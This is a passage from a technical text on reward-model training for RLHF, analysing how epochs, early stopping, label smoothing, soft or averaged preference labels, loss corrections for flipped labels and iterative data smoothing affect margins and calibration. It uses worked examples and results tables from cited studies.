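| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch improved the score in four of the five configurations, and a third epoch never improved on the second. Two of the four gains are small enough to be chance, since two of Malik and colleagues' models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. But when they picked the best model for each of eighteen combinations of base model and data, eight of those models had been trained for two epochs.

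Judging by the first three rows, the learning rate seems to matter as much as the number of epochs. In the gradient flow example, training time was the learning rate times the number of steps, and a rough equivalent here is the learning rate times the number of epochs. The score rises from 57.2 at the smallest product, 1 millionth, to a peak of 63.5 at 6 millionths, then falls to 49.8 at the largest, 60 millionths. Three epochs at the lowest rate and one epoch at the middle rate have the same product, and both score 60.0. The comparison is crude because a high learning rate can do harm of its own, but it suggests that some models trained for one epoch at a low rate were undertrained.

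None of this shows that the second epoch improved calibration. Most of the benchmark measures only accuracy. The Ties category also compares the gap between correct and incorrect responses with the spread among the correct ones, but multiplying all the scores by ten would change neither measure.

A second epoch can help a model rank responses better while making its probabilities worse, as in the example with three checkpoints. Suppose that after one epoch a model ranks the correct response first among four on 60% of items, and always gives its top-ranked response a probability of 60%. After two epochs, it ranks the correct response first on 63.5% of items but gives its top-ranked response a probability of 85%. If it splits the remaining probability equally among the other three responses, its log loss rises from 1.11 to 1.20.

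The labels may also help explain why Malik and colleagues saw gains where Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting. GPT-4o supplied the Tulu labels, and a single model's labels are probably more consistent than those from a group of people. The reward model would then have less noise to memorise on a second pass.

### What happened in downstream use

Malik and colleagues also tested some of the reward models in practice. For best-of-16 sampling, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model chose one. For reinforcement learning, they trained a language model against each reward model and averaged the trained model's scores over nine tasks. In four pairs of reward models, the listed settings differ only in the number of epochs.

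| Base model and data | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu after its own RL stage, both datasets | 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| | 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| | 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, lowest learning rate | 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| | 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, highest learning rate | 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
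| | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

In the first two pairs, the second epoch slightly improved best-of-16 results but not reinforcement learning results. Inflated margins would produce this pattern, because best-of-16 depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. But the differences are too small to establish that cause, since two reward models with the same listed settings led to language models that scored 59.5 and 60.3. In the other two pairs, longer training lowered best-of-16 results by 1.0 and 3.5 points and reinforcement learning results by half a point each.

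Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs doesn't inherently hurt downstream performance, and their results support this for the tasks they measured. However, they reported the language model's best intermediate checkpoint across a range of settings. This can hide the effects of inflated reward scores, because the best checkpoint may come before those scores do much damage. An average over tasks also wouldn't show whether answers had become longer or contained more lists.

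### What stopping does to a rare feature

In the two-feature example, A won 60 of its 100 comparisons and B won all 3, but both should get a weight of 0.405. A's weight reaches 0.37 by $t = 0.1$ and 0.40 by $t = 0.2$, while B's reaches only 0.14 and 0.28. B's weight passes 0.405 at about $t = 0.30$, so stopping before then keeps the weight of B, the rare feature, below A's.

The best time to stop is earlier than 0.30, because the same stopping time applies to every feature. Many other features will also appear in three comparisons and win 60% of the time in general, but some of them will lose two or three of the three by chance. Averaged over all possible records, the expected loss on new comparisons is lowest at about $t = 0.16$. B's weight is then 0.23, a little over half its correct value, and A's is already 0.40. A developer can find this compromise by stopping when held-out log loss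 is lowest, if the held-out data contain enough such features.

Early stopping also shrinks the weights of rare features that matter. Suppose responses with a fabricated citation appear in three comparisons and lose all three, and that people would reject such a response 95% of the time. The correct weight is −2.9, but at $t = 0.16$ the learned weight is only −0.23. With three labels, nothing in the training data distinguishes a serious fault from a harmless feature that lost three times by chance.

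### One step of gradient descent

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why short training works. Their Theorem 3.1 considers options that each have a free score, all starting equal. After one gradient step, the gap between any two options $a$ and $a'$ is

$$s_a - s_{a'} = \alpha\left[(W_a - L_a) - (W_{a'} - L_{a'})\right]$$

where $W$ and $L$ count an option's wins and losses, and $\alpha$ is proportional to the learning rate. The proof is short. When all the scores are equal, the model gives every outcome a 50% chance, so each win pushes a score up by the same amount and each loss pushes it down by that amount. (On the summed loss this amount is half the learning rate, a constant that Zhu and colleagues leave out.) One step therefore ranks the options by net wins.

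In the three-option example, option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose option 3 wins its only comparison, which is against option 1. The net wins are then 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. One training step correctly puts option 1 first, whereas the full fit puts option 3 infinitely far ahead of option 1.

But net wins depend on how often an option is compared, not just on how often it wins. An option that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has 20 net wins, while one that wins all 10 of its comparisons has only 10. More comparisons can also lower an option's rank. Options 2 and 3 have the same true score, but option 3 ranks well above option 2 because option 2 has had many more chances to lose. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that scores after one step can be far from the true scores.

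The ranking is sound when every option is compared with every other equally often. In that case, a higher score always means more expected wins. At the full fit, each option's expected wins equal its actual wins, so the full fit orders the options by net wins. Ouyang and colleagues' batches have this property. For nine ranked responses, the net wins are 8, 6, 4 and so on down to −8, and a single update pushes their scores in the labeler's order.

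### A feature that travels with quality

If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, the first training step gives each feature a weight proportional to its own net wins. A feature that people don't care about therefore wrongly gets a positive weight if it tends to appear in better responses.

Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons, one response is better and one uses bold text. The better response is the bold one in 80 of the comparisons, and it wins 80% of the time whether or not it is bold.

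| | Better response wins | Better response loses |
|---|---|---|
| Better response has bold text | 64 | 16 |
| Worse response has bold text | 16 | 4 |

The better response wins 80 comparisons and loses 20, for 60 net wins. The response with bold text wins $64 + 4 = 68$ and loses 32, for 36 net wins. The first step gives bold text $36/60 = 0.6$ times the weight it gives quality. The full fit gives bold text no weight, because a weight of 1.39 on quality alone predicts the correct 80% in both rows. These counts match the population exactly, so the full fit is also the population fit.

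The weight on bold text fades because of the 20 comparisons in which the worse response has bold text. In these, the margin is the weight on quality minus the weight on bold text. In the other 80, the margin is the sum of the two weights, and it grows four times as fast at first because there are four times as many of these comparisons. The weight on bold text disappears only when the margin in the 20 comparisons catches up.

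The next table shows both weights over time under gradient flow on the summed loss, as in the two-feature example. It also includes feature B, which has three separate comparisons.

| $t$ | Quality | Bold text | Bold text as a share of quality | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 39% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 26% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 12% | 0.28 |
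| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.63 |
| Population weight | 1.39 | 0 | 0% | 0.405 |

No single stopping time suits both problems. Training to $t = 0.5$ nearly removes the weight on bold text but gives B one and a half times its correct weight. Stopping at $t = 0.05$ keeps B small but leaves the weight on bold text at 39% of the weight on quality. At that point the model is underconfident about which response is better. It gives the better response a probability of 75% if it has the bold text and 62% if it doesn't, when both should be 80%. A calibration check would detect this underconfidence, but correcting it with temperature scaling would increase the weight on bold text, which is already too large.

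Several such features together can reverse the ranking. If headings also agree with quality 80% of the time, independently of bold text once quality is known, the first step gives each feature 0.6 times the weight it gives quality. A worse response with both features then outscores a better response with neither.

Early stopping based on held-out log loss would not end training after the first step in this example, because the loss on the 100 comparisons keeps falling. Stopping too early is a greater risk in a dataset with many rare features like B. As their weights grow too large, the total held-out loss can start to rise before the model has finished separating quality from the features that accompany it.

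### Limits of the linear case

The ratio of 0.6 depends on both features having the same scale. If a network represents bold text with values twice as large as those for quality, the first step also gives bold text twice the weight it would otherwise get. Its effect on the score is weight times value, so it quadruples, from 0.6 to 2.4 times that of quality. Quality is probably harder for a network to represent than bold text, so the linear example may understate the early reliance on formatting.

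The optimiser also affects the result. Adam, which both *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* and WorldPM used, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On a first step that uses the whole dataset, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the same amount. Bold text then gets as much weight as quality, and B gets as much as A, so the weights no longer follow the ranking by net wins. The effect is less simple with small batches, because most of them don't contain a given rare feature.

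Longer training removes the weight on bold text only if the model can measure quality and has no easier way to fit the conflicting comparisons. A large network can memorise the 20 pairs in which the worse response has bold text, rather than learn to ignore bold text in general. The training loss would fall either way. A developer can tell which happened by estimating the weights on held-out comparisons at several checkpoints and checking whether the weight on bold text shrinks relative to the weight on quality.

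## Softening the labels

Early stopping keeps margins small by cutting training short. Label smoothing changes the labels instead, so margins stop growing even if training continues. The developer picks a small number $e$ and replaces the hard labels 1 and 0 with $1 - e$ and $e$. At $e = 0.1$, the response that won a comparison has a target probability of 90% instead of 100%.

### A ceiling on each margin

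With smoothing, the loss for a winner's margin $m$ is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The push on the margin is now $1 - e - \sigma(m)$, which falls to zero when the model predicts $1 - e$. For a pair labelled once, the best margin is therefore

$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

Softening the labels counts each one as $1-e$ of a win and $e$ of a loss. The loss on a pair is then lowest when the reward gap is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 2.2 at $e = 0.1$ and 4.6 at $e = 0.01$, whereas a hard label would make the best gap infinite. A finite best fit therefore exists even when some choice of weights separates the winners from the losers perfectly.

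*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smoothed loss equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus $e \times m$, where $m$ is the margin. The added term grows by $e$ with each extra point of margin, so the margin stops growing when another point would reduce the ordinary loss by $e$ or less.

A smoothing value of 0.1 has different meanings in different software. *RRPO* (2025), which describes a reward model for emotional speech, uses a convention common in classification, where the smoothed-off probability is shared among all classes, including the correct one. With two classes, 0.1 gives the winner a target of 95% instead of 90%, which raises the ceiling on the reward gap from 2.2 to 2.9.

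### Labels that already disagree

Smoothing has a cost when the labels already reflect disagreement. If a share $p$ of people prefer a response, the average smoothed label is

$$e + p(1 - 2e)$$

With unlimited labels, the fitted margin matches this share instead of $p$.

| Share who prefer the response | Correct margin | Margin at $e = 0.01$ | Margin at $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.323 |
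| 70% | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.663 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 2.111 | 1.516 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 3.902 | 2.111 |
| 100% | Infinite | 4.595 | 2.197 |

Softening the labels shrinks strong preferences by a larger fraction than weak ones. At $e = 0.1$, a feature that wins 60% of the time loses a fifth of its weight, and one that wins 90% of the time loses almost a third. The ratio of the weaker feature's weight to the stronger one's rises from 0.18 to 0.21, and rescaling by a single temperature cannot restore the original ratio.

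That can change which response ranks higher. Suppose a correct answer wins 90% of otherwise equal comparisons, and each of five formatting features wins 60%. With the right weights, the correct answer outscores all five features together, 2.20 to 2.03. After smoothing at $e = 0.1$, it loses by 1.52 to 1.61. (This assumes that each training comparison isolates one feature.)

In the earlier two-feature example, where A won 60 of 100 comparisons and B won all 3, smoothing at $e = 0.1$ gives A a weight of 0.323 and B a weight of 2.197. B's weight is no longer infinite, but it is still 5.4 times too large, and the model predicts that B wins 90% of the time instead of the true 60%. Raising $e$ to 0.4 would give B the right weight but cut A's to 0.08. The smoothed weight doesn't depend on the number of labels, so B would get the same 2.197 if it had won all of 300 comparisons, which would be good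 evidence for a large weight.

Smoothing also has little effect early in training. Under the same gradient flow as before, B's weight at $t = 1$ is 0.85 with smoothing and 1.07 without. The ceiling makes a large difference only later, so a developer who trains for one short epoch may find that smoothing barely changes the margins.

If the network memorises A's comparisons one by one, label smoothing caps its confidence in each label at 90%, but the correct prediction for every pair is still a 60% probability that the list is preferred.

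### Several annotators per pair

Several people's labels for the same comparison can soften a target only where those people disagree. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which a developer can compute by averaging several people's votes. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) lets annotators choose from a graded scale, converts each grade to a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number as the label in the usual loss. Averaged votes are an unbiased estimate of people's preferences, so they avoid the shrinkage that smoothing causes.

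When a small group is unanimous by chance, though, the average label is exactly 1 or 0 and the margin is again infinite. Adding one imaginary vote for each response before averaging, which is equivalent to the uniform prior mentioned earlier, keeps the margin finite. Three unanimous votes then give a margin of 1.39 and ten give 2.40, so the limit rises with the number of votes, unlike the fixed limit from smoothing.

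The imaginary votes still shrink a feature's weight when many pairs share that feature. If each pair has one real vote, adding the imaginary votes is equivalent to smoothing with $e = 1/3$, which would reduce A's weight from 0.405 to 0.13. Imaginary votes are better suited to a model that fits each pair separately than to one that has already averaged over hundreds of pairs.

Collecting more votes doesn't guarantee that a reward model will give smaller margins on disputed comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their models on every annotator's label as a separate example, which has the same best fit as averaging the votes if each pair has the same number of annotators. These models still gave similar margins on disputed and high-agreement test pairs. This may be because it is hard to tell from the text of two responses whether people will disagree about them.

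*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the model's output instead of the label. The reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and its preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for the winner is higher than one drawn for the loser. If people disagree about a response, its predicted distribution can have two peaks, one high and one low. The ratings are bounded, but training with hard labels still pushes the winner towards the top of the scale and the loser towards the bottom, so the preference probability can approach 100%.

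### Three uses of preference strength

Annotators often record how much better the preferred response was. Developers have used these ratings as a soft target, as a weight on the loss, and as a margin that the preferred response must exceed. The table compares a target of 0.9, a loss weight of 3 and a required margin of 3. Its last column assumes unlimited labels, all with the same rating.

| Use of the rating | Loss for a winner's margin $m$ | Best margin for a pair labelled once | Weight of a feature that wins 60% |
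|---|---|---|---|
| Soft target | $-0.9\log\sigma(m) - 0.1\log\sigma(-m)$ | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| Loss weight | $-3\log\sigma(m)$ | Infinite | 0.405 |
| Required margin | $-\log\sigma(m - 3)$ | Infinite | 2.32 |

A loss weight of 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times, so one epoch trains it about as much as three epochs would. If strength ratings differ between wins and losses, the learned feature weights also stop representing choice rates. Suppose a list wins 60 of 100 comparisons slightly, rated 1, and loses 40 strongly, rated 3. Its feature weight becomes $\ln(60/120) = -0.69$, even though most people choose the list. A developer may want strength of preference to count, but the reward margin no longer predicts how many people will choose each response.

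Requiring a margin pushes scores further apart. When two scores are already 3 apart, the ordinary loss pushes with a strength of only 0.05, but a required margin of 3 raises this to 0.5. The requirement applies whether the list wins or loses, but the effects don't cancel. With this margin, a feature that wins 60% of the time ends up with a weight of 2.32, which predicts a 91% win rate. This inflation comes from the loss itself, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

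*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared a loss weight with a required margin. Three to five annotators judged most pairs and rated the winner slightly better, better or much better. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs whose three ratings were still far apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero. The rounding rule alone removed 22% of the samples. Annotator agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw ratings to 0.878. But the discarded pairs were the ones that could have taught the model to give small margins.

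They then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the remaining pairs, using the ratings 1, 2 and 3 as loss weights or required margins. The scores are accuracies on the original RewardBench.

| Starting model | Ordinary loss | Required margin | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

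The loss weight gave the best result in both rows. The differences are small, though, and the models in the first row used different learning rates. Accuracy also can't show which loss inflated the scores most. The comparison did not include a soft target.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared a soft target with a required margin, using preference strengths estimated by reward models instead of people. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged the labelled winner's margin for each training pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs in the Anthropic data that Bai and colleagues collected, so on average the models scored the labelled loser higher in those pairs, despite having been trained on the labels.

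The average margins were informative about label quality. The researchers had GPT-4 relabel held-out comparisons and sorted them into groups by average margin. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 16% of the time in the lowest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the highest.

The researchers converted the average margin to a probability with the logistic function for the soft target, and used the average directly as the required margin. The printed formula puts the required margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so the experiments presumably used the version in the table above. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at around step 4,500 with the ordinary loss and then fell markedly. It fell less with the required margin and stayed stable with the soft target.

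They also trained language models against these reward models and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those from ordinary RLHF, on 100 prompts per test. On harmful prompts, the soft target won 69 comparisons and lost 7, while the required margin won 22 and lost 6. On summaries like those in the training data, the two did about equally well, with 64 wins for the soft target and 65 for the required margin. The soft target therefore seems to help most where labels are noisy.

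But its ceilings can be very high. In one example, an assistant refuses to give out a singer's home address, and the ten models give the refusal an average margin of 9.16, which makes the soft target 99.99%, almost the same as a hard label. If the ten models are overconfident, targets based on their scores will be too.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the required margin from the reward model's own ability to generate text. Its Act-Adaptive Margin is the log-probability the model assigns to the winning response minus the log-probability it assigns to the losing one. If the winner is more probable, the model must score it higher by a wider margin. If the loser is more probable, the margin is negative and the loss is more lenient. A second loss term trains the model to keep generating good responses, so that these log-probabilities remain meaningful.

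Fang and colleagues tested this on role-playing dialogue, with fewer than 5,000 labelled comparisons for each of two qualities. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with human labels.

| Loss | Consistency with the character | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Act-Adaptive Margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Act-Adaptive Margin with the text-generation term | 68.6% | 66.4% |

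These gains are large, but the baseline was close to chance, and they don't measure whether the probabilities were right. The margin may also introduce a length effect. In the formula as printed, the log-probabilities are summed over tokens, so a longer response usually has a lower log-probability. The model must then separate the scores more when the losing response is longer than when the winning one is, which would bias it against longer responses. Averaging over tokens would remove most of this effect.

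### Correcting for wrong labels

Smoothing shrinks margins even when labels are plentiful. A developer could try to remove this bias by inverting the formula for the average smoothed label. A smoothed prediction $q$ would become

$$\frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

At $e = 0.1$, this turns feature A's 58% back into the correct 60%. But it turns feature B's 90% into 100%, which corresponds to an infinite margin.

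Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build a similar correction into the loss. They assume that each label starts out as a genuine preference and then flips with a known probability $e$. Their loss is

$$\frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) + e\log\sigma(-m)}{1 - 2e}$$

Smoothing adds a share of the reversed label's loss, whereas the correction subtracts it. For any fixed set of scores, the corrected loss, averaged over all the ways labels could have flipped, equals the loss on the unflipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the correction mainly for DPO and extend it to reward models.

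The average is right, but the push from a single label is larger:

| Loss | Push on the winner's margin |
|---|---|
| Hard label | $1 - \sigma(m)$ |
| Smoothed label | $1 - \sigma(m) - e$ |
| Corrected loss | $1 - \sigma(m) + e/(1-2e)$ |

At $e = 0.1$, the corrected push never drops below 0.125. When a pair has many labels, the flipped ones push back equally hard, and the margin settles at the right value. A pair with only one label has nothing pushing back, so its margin eventually grows in proportion to training time rather than to the logarithm of training time. The weights for feature B under gradient flow are as follows.

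| $t$ | Hard labels | Smoothed, $e = 0.1$ | Corrected, $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.12 | 5.77 |
| 100 | 5.69 | 2.20 | 39.5 |

The proof that the corrected method gives accurate weights assumes a limit on both the weights and the scores, so it doesn't rule out this growth. Developers who use the corrected loss need to impose such a limit by stopping training early or penalising large scores.

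The correction also depends on why labelers disagree. If A's 40 losses reflect real differences in taste, assuming that 10% of labels are wrong raises A's weight from 0.405 to 0.51. The same assumption would give an infinite negative weight to a fault that loses 95% of 1,000 comparisons, because randomly flipping 10% of labels would produce about 100 wins even if the fault always lost, and it won only 50.

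Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on comparisons where all the disagreement was artificial. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier decided which completion in each pair was more positive. They kept the pairs with a clear difference and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They trained each reward model on 16,000 comparisons, or 1.6 passes over the data, and then trained the language model against it. The average reward, as measured by the classifier, was 0.78 with hard labels, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 for hard labels without flips.

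These results support the correction when $e$ is known and training is short. Part of its advantage over smoothing may come from the size of the scores. At $e = 0.4$, smoothing turns a preference that everyone shares into a margin of 0.08, whereas training on the flipped hard labels without smoothing would give 0.41. If all the runs used the same drift penalty, the penalty would have held back the language model most in the smoothed run. With DPO, smoothing scored 0.83, hard labels 0.88, and the corrected loss 0.99.

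### Tests of smoothing on reward models

Wang, Gan and colleagues ran the most direct recent test. Their reward models read both responses and predict "A" or "B" as the next token, so the margin is the difference between the model's raw scores for those two tokens. They trained for one epoch on 400,000 comparisons with $e = 0.1$. The table shows accuracy for their ordinary generative models on held-out comparisons from the same source, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

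| Parameters | Smoothing | Same source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | None | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8 billion | Standard | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| 3 billion | None | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| 3 billion | Standard | 66.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| 3 billion | Their version | 66.7 | 80.2 | Not reported |

Standard smoothing helped slightly in five of the six comparisons. The paper's version, which divides the probability between "A" and "B" only, helped more. The paper doesn't specify what the standard version does, but smoothing for language models usually spreads $e$ over the whole vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, the losing label would get less than one millionth of the probability, and the limit on the margin would be about 14 instead of 2.2.

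In reinforcement learning with the 8-billion-parameter models, the trained language model's win rate against a fixed baseline, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 6.75% to 8.82% with standard smoothing. The reward in these runs was a probability between 0 and 1, so the benefit did not come from limiting an unbounded score.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, studied calibration in language models trained to follow instructions. They found that this training made calibration considerably worse and that label smoothing could preserve it, although the effect was much weaker in some settings, which they relate to the sizes of the model's hidden layer and vocabulary. It is unclear whether this applies to a reward model, which outputs a single number rather than choosing from a vocabulary.

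None of these studies measured feature weights with and without softened labels, and the nearest evidence is about answer length. In the experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, answers to difficult questions averaged 338 tokens after ordinary RLHF and 386 after training against the soft-target reward model. The longer answers may have been better, but softening the labels didn't make them shorter. In *GRAM*, adjusting for length lowered the win rate by about 0.9 points both with and without smoothing, so smoothing doesn't seem to have changed how much length mattered.

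### Choosing $e$ from repeated labels

Repeated labels of the same pair give a rough upper limit for $e$. If the reward model fits each pair separately, using one label per pair, its best prediction is the chance that another person would agree with that label, so $e$ should equal the rate at which two people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues measured 73% agreement, which would make $e$ 0.27 and limit the margin to 0.99.

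If the model instead learns one weight from many comparisons, the labels already contain the disagreement, and $e$ should be zero. Setting $e$ to 0.27 would reduce feature A's weight from 0.405 to 0.18. Real reward models memorise some comparisons and generalise from others, so the best $e$ is between zero and the disagreement rate.

To find the upper limit, a developer can take a random sample of the training pairs and ask one more person to judge each. With 500 pairs and a disagreement rate of 27%, the standard error is two percentage points. If the training labels are majority votes, the new judge should be someone who did not vote on that pair. Different kinds of prompt may need different limits, since people probably disagree less about whether code runs than about which poem is better.

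The same sample can turn strength ratings into soft targets. For example, the rates at which people repeated their own choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would give ceilings of 1.04 for "much better" and 0.35 for "slightly better", far below the margins of 3 and 1 that the same ratings would require. Targets based on a second person's choices would probably be even lower.

The developer can then train with several values of $e$ from zero up to the limit and compare log loss on held-out prompts. The held-out labels must be individual, unsmoothed choices, because smoothed labels would favour a model with the same bias. Accuracy is a poor substitute for log loss. When Wang, Gan and colleagues varied $e$, accuracy peaked at about 0.01 on comparisons from the training source but at 0.1 on RewardBench. The comparison should also cover several checkpoints, because a value that suits three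 epochs may be too large for one. A fitted temperature below 1 would indicate that smoothing has made the margins too small overall, though B's weight could still be too large while A's is too small.

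## Updating the labels between epochs

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, although an isolated label needs much more softening than one that agrees with hundreds of similar comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, softens each label by an amount that depends on the reward model's own predictions.

The first epoch uses hard labels. After each epoch, the developer computes the model's predicted probability for every training comparison and replaces the label with

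$$\text{new label} = (1 - \beta) \times \text{old label} + \beta \times \text{predicted probability}$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The same model then trains for another epoch on the new labels. For a ranking of several responses, the developer can treat each pair separately.

With $\beta = 0.7$, a label of 1 and a prediction of 60% give a new label of 0.72. The best margin for that comparison alone is then 0.94 instead of infinity. With a prediction of 95%, the new label would be 0.965 and the best margin 3.3, because the label changes less when the prediction is closer to it.

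Labels for lost comparisons also change. If the response with feature A lost and the model had predicted a 60% chance of it winning, its label rises from 0 to 0.42. Feature A won 60 of its 100 comparisons, so its average label after the update is $0.6 \times 0.72 + 0.4 \times 0.42 = 0.60$, the same as before. Fixed smoothing would have moved that average towards one half.

### Two speeds

The method depends on margins and labels changing at different speeds. A gradient step changes a pair's margin in proportion to the number of comparisons of that pair, but $\beta$ moves all labels at the same rate. When a pair has many comparisons, its margin reaches the value that people's choices support before the labels have changed much. A rare pair's label moves towards the model's initial prediction of 50% while the margin is still small, so further training soon has little effect on the margin.

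In the two-feature example, a hundred comparisons affect A's weight and three affect B's. Zhu and colleagues want $\beta$ to be far below the learning speed of common pairs and far above that of rare ones. If $\eta$ is the learning rate on the summed loss, $\beta$ should be far below $100\eta$ and far above $3\eta$. Those limits differ by a factor of only 33, so no value of $\beta$ is far from both. The range may be wider in a real dataset, where a feature such as length varies in nearly every comparison.

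### Where the weights settle

Theorem 3.3 in Zhu and colleagues' paper makes this argument precise for one pair with $n$ comparisons, of which the first response won a share $\mu$. The theorem replaces the algorithm's steps with differential equations, in which $\alpha n$ is the speed of the margin and $\beta$ the speed of the label. If training stops at a time $T$ with $\beta T \le \varepsilon$, the predicted probability differs from $\mu$ by at most

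$$\max\left(2(1 - e^{-\varepsilon}),\; e^{-\mu(1-\mu)\alpha n T}\right)$$

This bound is small when $\varepsilon$ is far below 1 and $\alpha n T$ is large. (The printed proof bounds the square of the difference, which is a weaker result, but a more direct argument gives the bound as stated.)

The same theorem shows that the equations have only one fixed point, with a margin of zero and a label of one half. The guarantee therefore holds only if the developer stops training in time. If the margin adjusts much faster than the labels, feature A's weight would fall from 0.405 to 0.18 by $T = 1/\beta$ and eventually to zero.

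A calculation suggests that the equations drive the labels to one half, but the algorithm as written does not. The equations use one shared label $y$ for all the comparisons of a pair, so a comparison that the response won has the label $y$ and one that it lost has $1 - y$. Suppose the response won 60% of the comparisons and $y$ has fallen to 0.6. The lost comparisons then have a label of 0.4, even though the model predicts 0.6 for them too. The average label is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, which pulls the margin down, and the decline continues until the label and the prediction both reach one half. In the algorithm, every comparison keeps its own label, which moves towards the model's prediction for it, so the labels of won and lost comparisons both approach 0.6.

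To find where training ends, let $k$ comparisons share one feature weight $w$, and let $\bar{y}$ be their average label, written as the probability that the response with the feature wins. When the steps are small, each one changes the weight by $\eta k(\bar{y} - \sigma(w))$ and the average label by $\beta(\sigma(w) - \bar{y})$. These changes have opposite signs and a fixed ratio, so the quantity

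$$\frac{w}{\eta k} + \frac{\bar{y}}{\beta}$$

never changes. It starts at $\mu/\beta$, because the weight starts at zero and the average label at $\mu$. Movement stops when the average label equals the prediction, which gives

$$\sigma(w) = \mu - \frac{\beta}{\eta k}\,w$$

The second term is small for a feature with many comparisons, so the prediction ends near the observed win rate. For a rare feature, the second term is large and keeps the weight near zero. The table shows the formula's results with $\eta = 0.001$ and one step per epoch.

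| $\beta$ | A's final weight | B's final weight | Predicted win rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 0.405 | Infinite | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 53% |

A $\beta$ of 0.003 gives B almost exactly the right weight only by luck. The same setting would give $-0.40$ to an equally popular feature that happened to lose all three of its comparisons.

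The calculation also conflicts with Theorem B.1 in the paper's appendix, under which all scores must be equal at any resting point. In the algorithm as written, any set of scores is a resting point once every label equals the model's prediction, because the gradient is then zero and the labels stop changing. Zhu and colleagues' equations also have resting points with unequal scores when $\mu = 1$, which is B's case and where the equations reduce to the formula above.

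For a linear reward model whose weights all start at zero, updating the labels is equivalent to penalising large weights in the small-step limit. Each weight follows exactly the path it would follow under hard labels with an added penalty of $\beta/2\eta$ times the sum of the squared weights. This equivalence is only a rough guide for neural networks, because their features change during training.

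The method also does not beat early stopping in this example. Stopping ordinary training at $t = 0.3$ gives B the same weight of 0.40 and gives A a weight of 0.405, compared with 0.36 when the labels are updated. The advantage of updating the labels is that the weights stay the same if training continues, whereas ordinary training has to stop at the right moment.

### How much depends on the first epoch

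In practice, each epoch contains many gradient steps, and the labels change only at the end of the epoch. At $\beta = 0.7$, the original hard labels make up 30% of the target after one update, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. The model therefore does most of its learning from the hard labels in the first epoch.

The next table shows how this changes B's weight over ten epochs. The first column gives the length of each epoch, $t$, which is the learning rate times the number of steps.

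| Length of an epoch | B after one epoch | B after ten, hard labels | B after ten, updated labels | A after ten, updated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.07 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
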